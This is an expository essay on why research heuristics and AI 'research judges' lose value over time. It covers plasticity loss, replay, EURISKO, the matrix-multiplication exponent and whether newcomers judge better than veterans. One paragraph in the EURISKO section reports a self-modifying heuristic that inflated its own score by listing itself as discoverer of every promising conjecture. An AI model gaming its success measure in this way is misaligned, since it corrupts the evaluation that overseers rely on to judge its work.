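A model can become harder to update even if it forgets nothing, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image-recognition networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each of which required telling two kinds of object apart. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model or worse. In similar experiments, many of the networks' units became inactive or redundant, which left less of the network available for learning.

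Another of their experiments shows when retraining from scratch works better than updating. They taught a network to recognise five classes of image, then added five more at a time until it had 100. At each stage they also trained a new network from scratch on the same classes. The updated network was more accurate at first because its earlier training helped. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting can't explain this, because the updated network kept training on the old classes.

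Dohare and colleagues prevented the loss with continual backpropagation, which repeatedly resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values. Keeping the weights small also helped. Several standard techniques, including the Adam optimizer, made the problem worse.

Language models lose plasticity more slowly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of one language at a time. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its error fell. The larger models at first learned Vietnamese faster with each cycle, but every model eventually started to learn it more slowly. For a model with P parameters, the decline began after roughly

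$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. A model ten times larger therefore lasts about 6.7 times as long.

The formula predicts that the decline starts at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These are long extrapolations from small models, but they agree with an earlier result. As Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues report, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that billion-parameter models fine-tuned less well after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, with no consistent sign of this in 7-billion-parameter models at 2 trillion. The paper itself adds that the damage may be unavoidable when the new task differs greatly from pretraining. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also saw the decline in models that trained on all eight languages mixed together, so it doesn't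 require changing data.

A laboratory can check for the problem by giving the same new outcomes and the same amount of training to two judges, one it has already updated many times and one restarted from an earlier base model. It then tests both on recent ideas that neither has seen. If the restarted judge does better, restarting is a better use of training than updating the old judge further. The loss sets in gradually, so updating can work better than restarting at first and worse later, and a single early comparison isn't enough.

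### When a model should forget

A research judge should stop recommending directions that no longer work, so some loss of old knowledge is desirable, although this section has so far counted every loss as a failure. Replay can prevent this useful forgetting. In the two-weight example, if larger models and more data together now add 20 points instead of 10, replaying the old projects would pull the prediction back towards 10. Self-generated examples carry the same risk because they preserve whatever the model predicted before.

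Li and colleagues found that replay helped in some fields and hurt in others. The table shows each model's prediction error minus that of a single model trained on all 114 months. Lower is better, and a negative value means the model predicted more accurately than the single model.

| Test material | Current period, new data only | Current period, half replay | Older periods, new data only | Older periods, half replay |
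|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | 0.048 | 0.000 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| Programming questions (Stack Overflow) | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.017 | 0.027 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | −0.020 | 0.020 |

Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a numerical library that dates back to 1995. It hurt performance on programming questions and on PyTorch, a machine-learning library from 2016, even for the older periods. Pages from before 2016 don't mention PyTorch, so replaying them took up training that could have covered it. These tests measure how well a model predicts text, which is easier than judging research, but using a single replay rate for all fields would probably be a mistake for a model that judges research too.

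The replay rate could instead depend on what the judge learns from an old example. General skills and results that still hold should keep the full rate. Outcomes that recent evidence contradicts should get less weight, or carry a date and a description of the conditions then. The judge can then learn that a direction paid off under those conditions, which remains true after the heuristic expires. Li and colleagues suggest both adaptive replay rates and dated training documents, but they haven't tested either.

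Old conditions may also return. If computing budgets stopped growing, for example, methods that work best at a fixed scale would become more valuable again. To test whether a judge would still perform well, a laboratory can set aside some pairs from each past period and never train on them. After each update, it measures the judge's error on each earlier period and subtracts the error of a reference model trained on all periods, as Li and colleagues did for the table above. The average difference shows how much accuracy the judge has lost.

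When a retrained research judge does worse on old pairs, it may have lost old knowledge, or it may only be applying current standards. The laboratory should therefore test each pair twice, once with no background and once with a description of the conditions at the time. If the description restores the right answer, the judge still has the old knowledge and can apply it in the right context. If it doesn't, the laboratory can briefly retrain a copy on a few outcomes from that period and see whether it recovers faster than a model that never learned them. It might, because O'Neill and colleagues found that facts their model could no longer use still kept about 69% of the boost that training had given to the probability of the original statement. They didn't test whether the facts were recoverable.

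The simplest safeguard is to keep the old judges. Storing a model costs little compared with training one, and a laboratory can test its archived judges on each new batch of outcomes. If a judge from three years ago starts to predict those outcomes better than the current one, the conditions the older judge learned from may have returned.

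## Telling lasting heuristics from those that expire

A laboratory can't know for certain which of its heuristics are about to expire, but if it writes down why each one works, it can often tell which developments would make that heuristic stop working. This could help it relearn only the heuristics that are expiring.

### A procedure for sorting heuristics

The procedure below is a meta-heuristic, meaning a general rule for finding, testing or discarding more specific research heuristics.

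1. Write down the conditions that the heuristic relies on.
2. Ask which of those conditions progress in the field would change.
3. Test the heuristic on results from earlier regimes, preferably ones in which those conditions differed.
4. Record exceptions, and check whether they cluster in recent work.

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) uses three rules for cleaning up chemical spills to show why the conditions matter. The rules recommend lime for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out, someone might use lye, which also neutralises acid. Lye is a good replacement for lime on acetic and hydrochloric acid, but not on sulphuric acid, because lime also forms an insoluble compound with it that settles out. Readers can't tell this from the rules unless each one includes the reason for using lime.

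Heuristics that depend on prices, tools or the scale of experiments are at risk because progress often changes these. Heuristics that depend on the limits of whoever does the research are also at risk. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat advised people who build discovery programs to avoid well-explored fields such as mathematics. He argued that until a machine could match human breadth of insight and analogy, its main advantage would lie in exploring new fields. In 2026 AI models solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, so his reason no longer holds. Because he had stated it, readers could have known to watch for machines overcoming that limit.

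The third step counts regimes rather than results, so a heuristic that worked in 500 projects under one regime has passed only one test. The step should also include heuristics that the field has dropped, because a list of only the ones people still remember will make survival look more common than it is.

A laboratory should check statistically whether exceptions to a heuristic are becoming more common. Suppose a heuristic has had 12 exceptions in its last 60 uses. If they occur at random, the latest 20 uses should contain about four, and there is only about a 1% chance of eight or more. A laboratory that checks a hundred heuristics this way should still expect about one false alarm. The laboratory should also look at what the exceptions have in common. If all eight involve very large models, adding a size limit to the heuristic may be better than discarding it. This step works poorly for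 advice against trying something, as the 3SUM hypothesis showed.

### Five examples

The lifetimes in this table are rough guesses.

| Heuristic | What it relies on | What would end it | Likely life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a research judge with a learning rate of 0.0000008 | A particular training algorithm and batch size | A new training recipe | Months |
| Increase model size and training data equally | Enough new data, and training as the main cost | A shortage of data, or very heavy use of the finished model | Years |
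| If a change helps in several small runs, try it in a large one | Benefits that carry over to larger scales | Methods that work only at large scale | Years |
| Prefer methods that keep improving with more computing power | Growing computing budgets | A halt in that growth | As long as budgets grow |
| Run the cheapest test that could kill the idea first | Costly tests and decisive failures | Tests so cheap that their order doesn't matter | Indefinite |

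The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, comes from Scientific Judge. Tong and colleagues list the same value for all eight of their models, so it isn't tied to one model size. But they used only one training algorithm and give no reason to expect the value to work with another.

The second heuristic replaced one that had lasted two years. The newer heuristic minimises the cost of training, but a developer who expects its model to answer billions of questions may save money overall by training a smaller model for longer. The heuristic can therefore expire even if nobody finds an error in it.

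The last heuristic rests on arithmetic. Suppose test A takes one day of computing and kills 30% of ideas, while test B takes 90 days and kills 60%. Running A first takes 1 + 0.7 × 90 = 64 days on average, and running B first takes 90 + 0.4 × 1 = 90.4 days. If $c$ is a test's cost and $p$ is its chance of killing the idea, A should come first when

$$\frac{p_A}{c_A} > \frac{p_B}{c_B}.$$

So the usual wording is slightly wrong, because a test that takes few resources but almost never rules anything out should come later. The inequality will never expire, but a laboratory needs current values of $p$ and $c$ to use it. The laboratory also has to be sure that a failure is decisive, because a small training run would wrongly reject a method that works only at large scale.

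### Why general rules narrow the search less

A general rule lasts because it assumes little about the field, but for the same reason it rules out few research directions. For example, the cheapest-test rule helps a laboratory decide how to test an idea but not which of a thousand ideas to test.

A hypothetical comparison shows what this costs. A laboratory starts ten projects a month, of which 10% succeed. A general rule raises the success rate to 15% permanently, which adds half a success a month. A specific rule raises it to 40%, adding three successes a month, but only within the current regime. If a regime lasts $R$ months and the laboratory needs the first $L$ of them to find the new specific rule, the average gain from specific rules is

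$$3\left(1 - \frac{L}{R}\right)$$

successes a month. That is more than the general rule adds unless relearning takes up over five sixths of the regime. Specific knowledge can therefore be worth having even if it expires quickly. With a two-year regime and six months of relearning, it adds 2.25 successes a month. If regimes shrink to ten weeks and relearning still takes six months, it adds nothing, and only the general rule is left.

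### What AM and EURISKO found

Lenat's two discovery programs ran into this trade-off. AM started with 243 heuristics and basic concepts from set theory, and looked for new concepts by changing the definitions of old ones. Each definition was a short Lisp program. The definition of a set of sets, for example, checked that an object was a set and that each of its members was too. AM could replace "set" with "list" to get another meaningful concept. It eventually rediscovered arithmetic.

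Lenat later thought AM's success had been something of a fluke. Lisp matches mathematics so closely that a small change to a useful definition often produces another useful one. As AM built on its own discoveries, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changing them produced fewer useful concepts. AM needed heuristics suited to the new fields it had reached but couldn't find them. Lenat and Brown also describe this lack as AM's ultimate limitation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

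EURISKO, the successor, could modify its own heuristics. At first the changes nearly always produced useless rules. The results improved after Lenat split each heuristic into many small parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3.

One heuristic had worked many times, so EURISKO tried to generalize it by replacing an "and" in its conditions with "or". The new version looked relevant more often but turned out to be relevant no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as never making that replacement in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these rules were probably too broad, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time, recorded the results, and kept two.

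A program that revises its own heuristics needs a measure of success that those heuristics can't change. In Lenat's program EURISKO, one new heuristic reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever the program produced a promising conjecture. Lenat had to protect a small part of the code from modification.

The best evidence about which of EURISKO's heuristics lasted comes from the war game Traveller, in which players design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. After each simulated battle, EURISKO compared the two fleets and turned the differences into design rules. In 1981 it won a national tournament with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, while almost all the other players had about 20 large ships with huge guns. Lenat had checked the program's work about every twelve hours of computing and removed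 rules he thought were bad, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the win.

The organisers then changed the rules, and many of EURISKO's designs and specific design rules became illegal or useless. Lenat reports that most of its general heuristics were still valid. One was that the right choice is almost always near an extreme but not quite at it. EURISKO used this heuristic in designing its 1982 fleet, which won again. But most of the new ships were very fast and had no armour, the opposite of the year before. The heuristic couldn't have determined which extreme to choose, so the program had to work that out under the new rules. This was only one rule change in one game, and Lenat doesn't count how many heuristics survived.

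EURISKO also included the most general heuristics, known as weak methods, such as generating candidates and testing each one. Few of these produced a useful result, and Lenat found it more efficient to write a specific heuristic for each new situation. In mathematics, the program examined a thousand new concepts in about 500 hours but found no powerful heuristics specific to sets or numbers. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that AM had not led to a generation of automated super-mathematicians. By then Lenat had come to believe that intelligent behaviour depends mostly on specific knowledge, and he had begun Cyc, a project to write down a vast amount of everyday knowledge for computers.

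### How much learned judgment carries over between fields

If Lenat was right, most of a learned judge's skill should be specific to the fields it trained on. Tong and colleagues tested this by training a second version of each judge on only the computer science pairs. Training on every field raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy across all fields from 69.7% to 82.7%, while training on computer science alone raised it to 76.4%. Some of the gain from computer science training was in computer science itself, but accuracy also rose by 3.4 points in mathematics, 6.5 in physics and 7.2 in the remaining fields.

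The table shows accuracy in physics, which is the most demanding comparison because physics papers make up most of the full training set and the computer science versions trained on none of them.

| Base model | Untrained | Trained on computer science only | Trained on all fields | Share of the gain without physics papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.8% | 60.6% | 74.1% | 39% |
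| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.3% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.2% | 76.5% | 77.1% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8% | 66.5% | 73.2% | 72% |

The two largest Qwen2.5 models learned nearly as much from computer science papers as from the full training set, while the Qwen3 models learned only about two fifths as much. The experiment shows that some learned judgment is general, but not how much, because it doesn't explain why the two model families differ.

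The general part may be a sense of which papers attract citations, such as those with broad topics or widely usable methods. It seems to be more than a preference for famous authors and institutions. When Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same computer scientist, the Qwen3 judges trained on all fields still did at least eight points better than their base models.

Results in biology were weaker. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, training on all the arXiv fields raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 65.0% to 70.6%, a difference of nine pairs. With the same training, Qwen3-4B got only five more pairs right than before. The 30B judge did worse in biology than in any of the four arXiv groups, even though the papers in the biology pairs differed widely in citations, which should have made them easy to rank.

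A signal that works in several fields can't depend much on the current methods of any one of them, so progress in one field is unlikely to make it stop working. A laboratory with few past regimes to test a heuristic on can therefore test it in other fields instead. The stable criteria in the Duke study fit this reasoning, though the study covered only about three weeks. A change that affects every field at once, such as a surge in AI-written papers, could still make a general signal stop working. A more direct test would be to give the computer science judges 2025 papers from other fields and see whether the gains that carried over also last longer.

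### Whether skill at exploration is what lasts

Perhaps skill at exploring a field remains useful after judgments about the field expire. People who explore well look for observations that could change their minds and plan experiments to get them. Those habits are useful in many fields, and researchers need them when a regime ends. If this is right, a laboratory should care more about how fast its researchers and models learn a new area than about keeping each of their current judgments up to date.

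However, a researcher also needs current knowledge to choose an informative experiment. If a yes-or-no experiment has a probability $p$ of coming out "yes", the information to expect from it, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A researcher who thinks both answers are equally likely expects one bit from the experiment, the maximum. But if recent work has made "yes" 99% likely, the experiment provides only about 0.08 bits. The researcher followed a sound rule, to test what is most uncertain, but learned almost nothing because the estimate of $p$ was out of date.

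Skill at exploration can replace expired heuristics only as fast as new information arrives. EURISKO could adapt to new rules for the game Traveller within a year because each simulated battle took at most half an hour. If each trial took three months, the same skill would produce four results a year per line of work. Reading recent papers helps, but other people have to produce the results in them first. The skill is therefore most valuable in fields with fast feedback, where specific knowledge is also easiest to replace.

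### The exponent of matrix multiplication

In October and November 2026, two results on matrix multiplication made several specific heuristics obsolete but left more general ones intact. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power for which two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in about $n^{\omega}$ arithmetic operations. The textbook method gives an upper bound of 3, which Volker Strassen lowered to 2.81 in 1969 and later work lowered to 2.371177. The product has $n^2$ entries, so ω can't be below 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

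Researchers who expected ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, to be 2 had little evidence for it. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that earlier proofs had shown only that the number of operations needed is at least a constant multiple of $n^2$, which left 2 possible. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions came down to "a sense of how the world should be". Renfei Zhou, who helped set one of the records, described the aim as seeing "how close to two you can come" (quotation reprinted by IFLScience). On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, along with a version in Lean.

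OpenAI had found the faster method in October by changing the starting point to polynomial multiplication. Earlier records came from refining the laser method, which starts from an identity that Coppersmith and Winograd published in 1990. The latest refinement had lowered the exponent by about 0.00016, while OpenAI's method lowered it by 0.12.

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit version of the method. Suppose someone wants to multiply one polynomial $A$ by $c+1$ others, $P_1$ to $P_{c+1}$, using only $c$ multiplications. They multiply $A$ by the differences $P_j - zP_{j+1}$, then shift and add the results. Everything cancels except the two ends:

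$$\sum_{j=1}^{c} z^{j-1}A\,(P_j - zP_{j+1}) = AP_1 - z^{c}AP_{c+1}.$$

If $c$ is large enough, the two remaining terms don't overlap, so the first coefficients give $AP_1$ and the differences then give the other products in turn. The gap between the two terms has room for part of one more product, which makes $c+2$ outputs from $c$ multiplications. By repeating the trick in many variables, Pass can reach any exponent above

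$$\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{\log\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1+\frac{2}{c}\right)}.$$

With $c = 10$, the exponent is about 2.367, already below the old record. As $c$ grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and the exponent approaches 9/4.

The two results ended the expectation that ω is 2, along with any plan that depended on it. They also ended two pieces of advice on how to lower the exponent:

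- refine the laser method;
- keep looking for a smaller exponent by any method, since none exists.

Earlier methods stalled near 2.37, which is 0.12 above the true value, so most of the obstacle must have been the methods themselves. Maier suggests instead that they stalled because the true value isn't 2.

Strassen's more general heuristic survived. He found a way to multiply small blocks with seven multiplications instead of eight, then applied it repeatedly to larger matrices. Pass also looks for a saving on blocks of a fixed size and applies it repeatedly. He keeps Bini's old technique of allowing a small error during the calculation and removing it at the end. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists Bini's technique among the tools OpenAI reused, along with the asymptotic spectrum, Strassen's framework for comparing such problems. These tools lasted for decades, but researchers didn't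 learn from any of them that polynomial multiplication was the right place to start. The advice to programmers hasn't changed either, because the new algorithm has enormous constant factors.

Another heuristic is to try a different method when somebody proves a limit on what the current one can achieve. Researchers often follow it, and it has been right once and wrong once. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) cites several earlier papers on the limits of the Coppersmith–Winograd approach, and moving away from that approach turned out to be right. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam then proved that the polynomial argument can't go below 9/4. Looking for another method to go lower was a mistake this time, because no such method exists.

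Watching for exceptions would not have warned anyone that ω might not be 2, because each new record brought the known exponent closer to 2 and so seemed to support the expectation that ω equals 2. Writing down the conditions would have been more useful, because it would have shown how much the expectation depended on a sense of elegance.

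## Deciding when newcomers judge better than veterans

Specialists in matrix multiplication learned from their colleagues to expect an exponent of 2. A newcomer without that training would have had nothing to unlearn. Many people think newcomers often have this kind of advantage, so those with less invested in a field's old ways choose better directions when it changes fast. If they are right, a laboratory whose heuristics are expiring should give more say to new researchers or freshly trained models.

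A newcomer can be a novice, who is new to research, or an outsider, who is experienced but new to the field. Novices tend to use newer ideas, and outsiders have revived some fields after a leading scientist died. It is much less clear that either group does well because the veterans' heuristics have expired.

### When an expired heuristic does harm

Suppose novices with no heuristics pick a successful direction 10% of the time. Veterans succeed 20% of the time where their heuristics still hold, but only 5% where they have expired, because the old advice leads them back to exhausted directions. If a share $x$ of the heuristics has expired, the veterans' success rate is

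$$0.20(1-x) + 0.05x = 0.20 - 0.15x,$$

which falls below 10% once $x$ exceeds two thirds. With a half-life of two years, veterans who learned nothing new would reach that point after about 3.2 years. With a half-life of ten weeks, they would reach it in 16 weeks.

Novices can judge better than veterans only if veterans keep following expired heuristics that have become harmful, or if the novices have learned something newer. If expired heuristics were merely useless, veterans would match novices where a heuristic had expired and beat them everywhere else.

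Few studies measure these success rates. Most record who accepts a new theory, cites recent papers or wins prizes, all of which can vary with age for reasons other than quality of judgment.

### Who accepts new theories

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. Sociologists call this Planck's principle. His own experience fits it poorly, because physicists accepted his early work on heat in just over ten years, and Ludwig Boltzmann, who helped persuade them, was 14 years older than Planck.

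In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's principle on British scientists' responses to Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Among those who accepted evolution by 1869, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so. The small minority who still rejected it were almost ten years older on average. The medical humanities journal Hektoen International says a study of 78 scientists over the same decade showed that age had no influence, but that claim is too strong if the holdouts are counted.

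The sociologist Peter Messeri found that older scientists are sometimes quicker to accept a new theory. He followed 96 North American earth scientists through the arrival of plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's crust consists of moving plates. Those who had adopted the idea of a mobile crust by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who hadn't. After new evidence made the idea respectable in 1966, the gap narrowed and then reversed. Messeri's explanation is that senior scientists risk less professionally when they support a theory that most colleagues consider absurd.

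All of this evidence concerns theories that were eventually accepted. Someone who accepted every new theory would seem to have good judgment in such a study, so a fair test would also count how many young and old scientists adopted new theories that turned out to be wrong.

### How research changes over a career

*Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022) tracked about 1.1 million researchers with careers of at least twenty years. Over a forty-year career, the average age of the work a researcher cited rose from about eight years to twelve. The work a researcher cited most was most likely to date from just before their first paper. References aged faster for researchers who had an early success, while those who changed topics or institutions, or worked with younger colleagues, cited newer work.

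As researchers' careers go on, the age of the work they cite rises by only about a month per year. It would rise by a full year every year if they stopped reading new papers, so they evidently replace most of their reading as they go. Even after forty years, they mostly cite work that appeared long after their training.

Cui and colleagues also found that new topics appear more slowly in fields with a larger share of veterans. The share of veterans tends to rise before the slowdown, which they consider a sign of possible causation. But young researchers may avoid fields they expect to slow down, which would produce much the same statistics.

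*The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) reports that after about age 40, scientists tend to keep a basic set of references and follow new publications less actively. Yet the average impact of professors' work declines from age 28 to 50 and then rises. If relying on older references steadily damaged judgment, impact should keep falling, unless the professors who still publish late in life are more able than those who have stopped.

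Biomedicine provides the clearest evidence on the use of new ideas. Packalen and Bhattacharya's *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (2019) analyzed the text of 20 million articles and found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on recent ideas. Teams with a young first author and a more experienced last author, usually the head of the laboratory, tried newer ideas than any other combination, so experience doesn't seem to stop a team from trying new things. But trying ideas early doesn't show an ability to choose ones that work, because a researcher who picked new ideas at random would also try them early.

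An article in *Science* in May 2026, also by Cui, Wu and Evans with a fourth author, tries to measure the results of the work. According to Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, it covers 12.5 million researchers. As they age, they make more connections between previously unconnected ideas, but their papers become less disruptive. The disruption index behind that second finding counts three kinds of later paper:

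$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}.$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_j$ the number that cite both, and $N_k$ the number that cite only the references. A high score is supposed to mean that the paper has replaced the work it built on.

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, give good reasons to doubt that a high disruption score indicates innovation. A paper cited by only three later papers can score 0.33. Iraq and Nigeria have the highest shares of papers with a positive score (57.5% and 56%), while China, whose scientists have similarly short careers, has 26.9%. A paper with little-known references tends to score high, because later papers that cite it are unlikely to cite those references too. If young researchers cite differently from senior ones, they could score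 higher for that reason alone.

Still, the decline with age isn't limited to one index. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) recalculated the decline with four measures and at least ten years of citations, and all four fell as careers lengthened. The two measures most closely related to disruption fell most, so the original index probably exaggerates the decline.

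The *Science* paper also used the end of mandatory retirement for US professors in 1994 as a natural experiment. Afterwards, US papers cited older work relative to British ones. Larrègue and Gingras point out that the effect was only about 0.3 years and statistically significant only for 1998 and 1999. In Steimer's press account, Evans calls older scientists "largely immune to new ideas". Neither the retirement data nor the slow rise in reference age supports a claim that strong.

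### After a leading scientist dies

Deaths provide a better natural experiment because they usually have nothing to do with how promising a field is. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares 3,076 small fields in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before dying, while still active, between 1975 and 2003, to 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientists lived. It defines the fields by subject keywords and the words in titles and abstracts, so the boundaries don't depend on who cited or worked with whom.

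After a death, the star's former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the field, and everyone else published 8.6% more. The extra papers were unusually good by citations:

| Papers by people who had never worked with the star | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| Least-cited quarter of all papers | −3% (within the margin of error) |
| Between the top 5% and the top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |
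| Cite earlier work in the field | −2% (within the margin of error) |
| Cite no earlier work in the field | +14% |

Most of the authors were outsiders, but few were novices. They took up the field's central questions but drew on newer and different literature. The field had apparently been missing productive directions that experienced people elsewhere could already see.

The timing suggests that the increase came from outsiders becoming more willing to enter the field, rather than from fresh judgment beating stale judgment, since their knowledge didn't improve on the day the star died. The increase was concentrated in fields that had lost an especially prominent scientist. It was 13% where the star was above the median in citations and 4% where the star was below it. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

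The deaths also occurred in ordinary periods of steady progress, so although the study shows that established fields can shut out good ideas, it does not show that outsiders judge better when conditions change fast. It covers only the life sciences, and the outsiders' papers seldom overturned earlier results.

### Quantum mechanics and the burden of knowledge

Physics in the 1920s is the usual example of a revolution by the young. *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) examines how old Nobel laureates were when they did their prizewinning work, and Scientific American's *Age for Nobel-Winning Work Rises* gives the figures for 525 laureates. Before 1905, about two thirds had done the work before turning 40, but by 2000 most had done it later. In physics, however, the age fell during the quantum revolution, and as late as 1934 more than three quarters of the physics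 prizes were for work by people under 40.

Physicists at that time cited mostly recent papers. In an account by the Kellogg School of Management (2011), Bruce Weinberg takes this as a sign that older scientists had no advantage from knowing more of the older literature. That is a weaker claim than saying their knowledge misled them, and the difference matters in the calculation above. If veterans' extra knowledge has merely become useless, they judge no better than novices. To judge better than veterans, novices would then need some other advantage, such as more time or better training in the new mathematics.

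The prizes have other explanations too. Jones and Weinberg found that changes in laureates' ages closely followed changes in the age at which scientists finished their training and in the share of prizewinning work that was theoretical. Most laureates in the early twentieth century had a doctorate by 25. Data on winners also don't count the young physicists who backed a direction that failed.

The economist Benjamin Jones attributes the long rise in laureates' ages to the "burden of knowledge". He argues that as a field accumulates results, each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. In *As Science Evolves*, he describes how researchers therefore specialise more narrowly and rely more on teams, and how fewer make a major contribution while young.

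A revolution can reduce this burden by making some of the old knowledge unnecessary. Faster progress could help or hurt novices, depending on whether new results replace what researchers must know or add to it. OpenAI's new starting point for matrix multiplication let a newcomer skip the details of the laser method. The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis added to the burden, because theorists still need to know the old reductions and now need to know the algorithm too.

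### What it costs to change fields

Outsiders don't seem to have a general advantage. Ryan Hill and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the further a researcher's new work was from their previous work, the less impact it had. They found this "pivot penalty" across fields and career stages, and in patents as well as papers.

The pivot penalty and the success of outsiders after a star's death can both be real, because they involve different comparisons. Hill and colleagues compared researchers' moves of different sizes, while Azoulay and colleagues compared fields with and without a star's death. Suppose 8% of an outsider's papers in their original field become highly cited, and 6% do after a move, while the rate for researchers already in the new field is 5%. The outsider does worse than before the move but still better than the researchers already there.

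A change of regime should shrink the penalty for switching fields, because it also makes the experience of those who stay less valuable. But old knowledge can remain valid when there is a sudden change in which topics matter. Hill and colleagues found substantial penalties among researchers who switched to COVID-19 work. The pandemic made the subject urgent, but what virologists already knew about viruses was still correct, so people from distant fields started at a large disadvantage. If newcomers' advantage comes from expired heuristics, it should appear only where veterans' methods have stopped working.

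*The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) sorted 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years by how widely they explored fields. Late in their careers, those who explored most were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper as the narrowest specialists were early in theirs. The widest explorers also published less for much of their careers. These results again rely on the disruption index, and people who change fields easily may differ in other ways from those who don't, so a specialist wouldn't necessarily benefit from exploring more.

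### Four explanations for a newcomer advantage

Only one of the usual explanations for newcomers' success involves veterans' research taste going out of date. The others can account for that success even if veterans know exactly which directions are best.

| Explanation | Why newcomers would do better | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated heuristics | Veterans follow advice that no longer works | Veterans make worse predictions even with nothing at stake |
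| Sunk investment | Switching would cost veterans equipment, skills or reputation | Veterans predict well but don't act on their predictions |
| Control over funding and journals | Veterans keep rival work from getting money or attention | Newcomers succeed more once the gatekeepers leave |
| Selection of who enters | Mostly people with a promising idea bother to enter | The advantage disappears when newcomers are chosen at random |

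There is little evidence that the stars directly controlled who entered their fields. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Removing those six from the data hardly changed the results. The stars' surviving collaborators may have mattered more. Azoulay and colleagues found less entry where those collaborators could limit access to funding or journals, although these comparisons are only correlational.

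Sunk investment could explain the finding that early success speeds up intellectual ageing. Evans compares well-known scholars to ageing musicians whose fans want to hear the old hits. Selection could explain the results on outsiders, because people who give up an established position in another field presumably have a reason to move. Outdated heuristics could explain the ageing reference lists, but so could a lack of time, since senior scientists do more administration and reviewing.

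Researchers could separate bad judgment from the other causes by asking novices and veterans to predict the results of the same unpublished experiments and paying them for accuracy, since making a prediction doesn't require anyone to abandon a line of work or let a rival into a journal. The tests described earlier, in which language-processing researchers guessed which of two ideas had performed better, already have a suitable format. The organisers would need to record each participant's years in the field and include ideas from before and after a known change of regime. If outdated heuristics are the cause, veterans should do better than novices on the older ideas and worse on the newer ones.

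### Why young authors in AI prove little

AI research seems a natural place to look for a newcomer advantage, but simply counting young authors would be misleading. If the number of AI researchers grew at 0.28 a year, as arXiv submissions did, and nobody left, the share who had entered within the past five years would be

$$1 - e^{-0.28 \times 5} \approx 75\%.$$

If recent entrants make up 75% of a field's authors, they would write roughly three quarters of its leading papers even if experience made no difference. The useful figure is their share of leading-paper authors divided by their share of all authors. If those shares were 80% and 75%, the ratio would be only 1.07. Even a higher ratio could reflect which laboratories have the most computing power and whom they hire, rather than better judgment among newcomers.

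AI tools may also change who chooses research directions. University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI became research leaders 1.4 years earlier than those who didn't. But adopting AI also reduced the range of topics that scientists studied by 4.63%. Newer leaders evidently won't always explore more widely when everyone uses similar tools.

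### Which explanations apply to AI models

A freshly trained model has no career to protect, and a fresh start can restore a network's ability to learn. But a model that learns equally from every paper starts out more like a widely read veteran than a novice, because most of a field's literature predates any recent change. If a regime ended a year ago in a field whose output has long grown at a rate of 0.04 a year, about 4% of the field's papers have appeared since then. At a rate of 0.28, the share is still only 24%. Language models' tendency to favor older references, described earlier, also suggests that they start out more like veterans.

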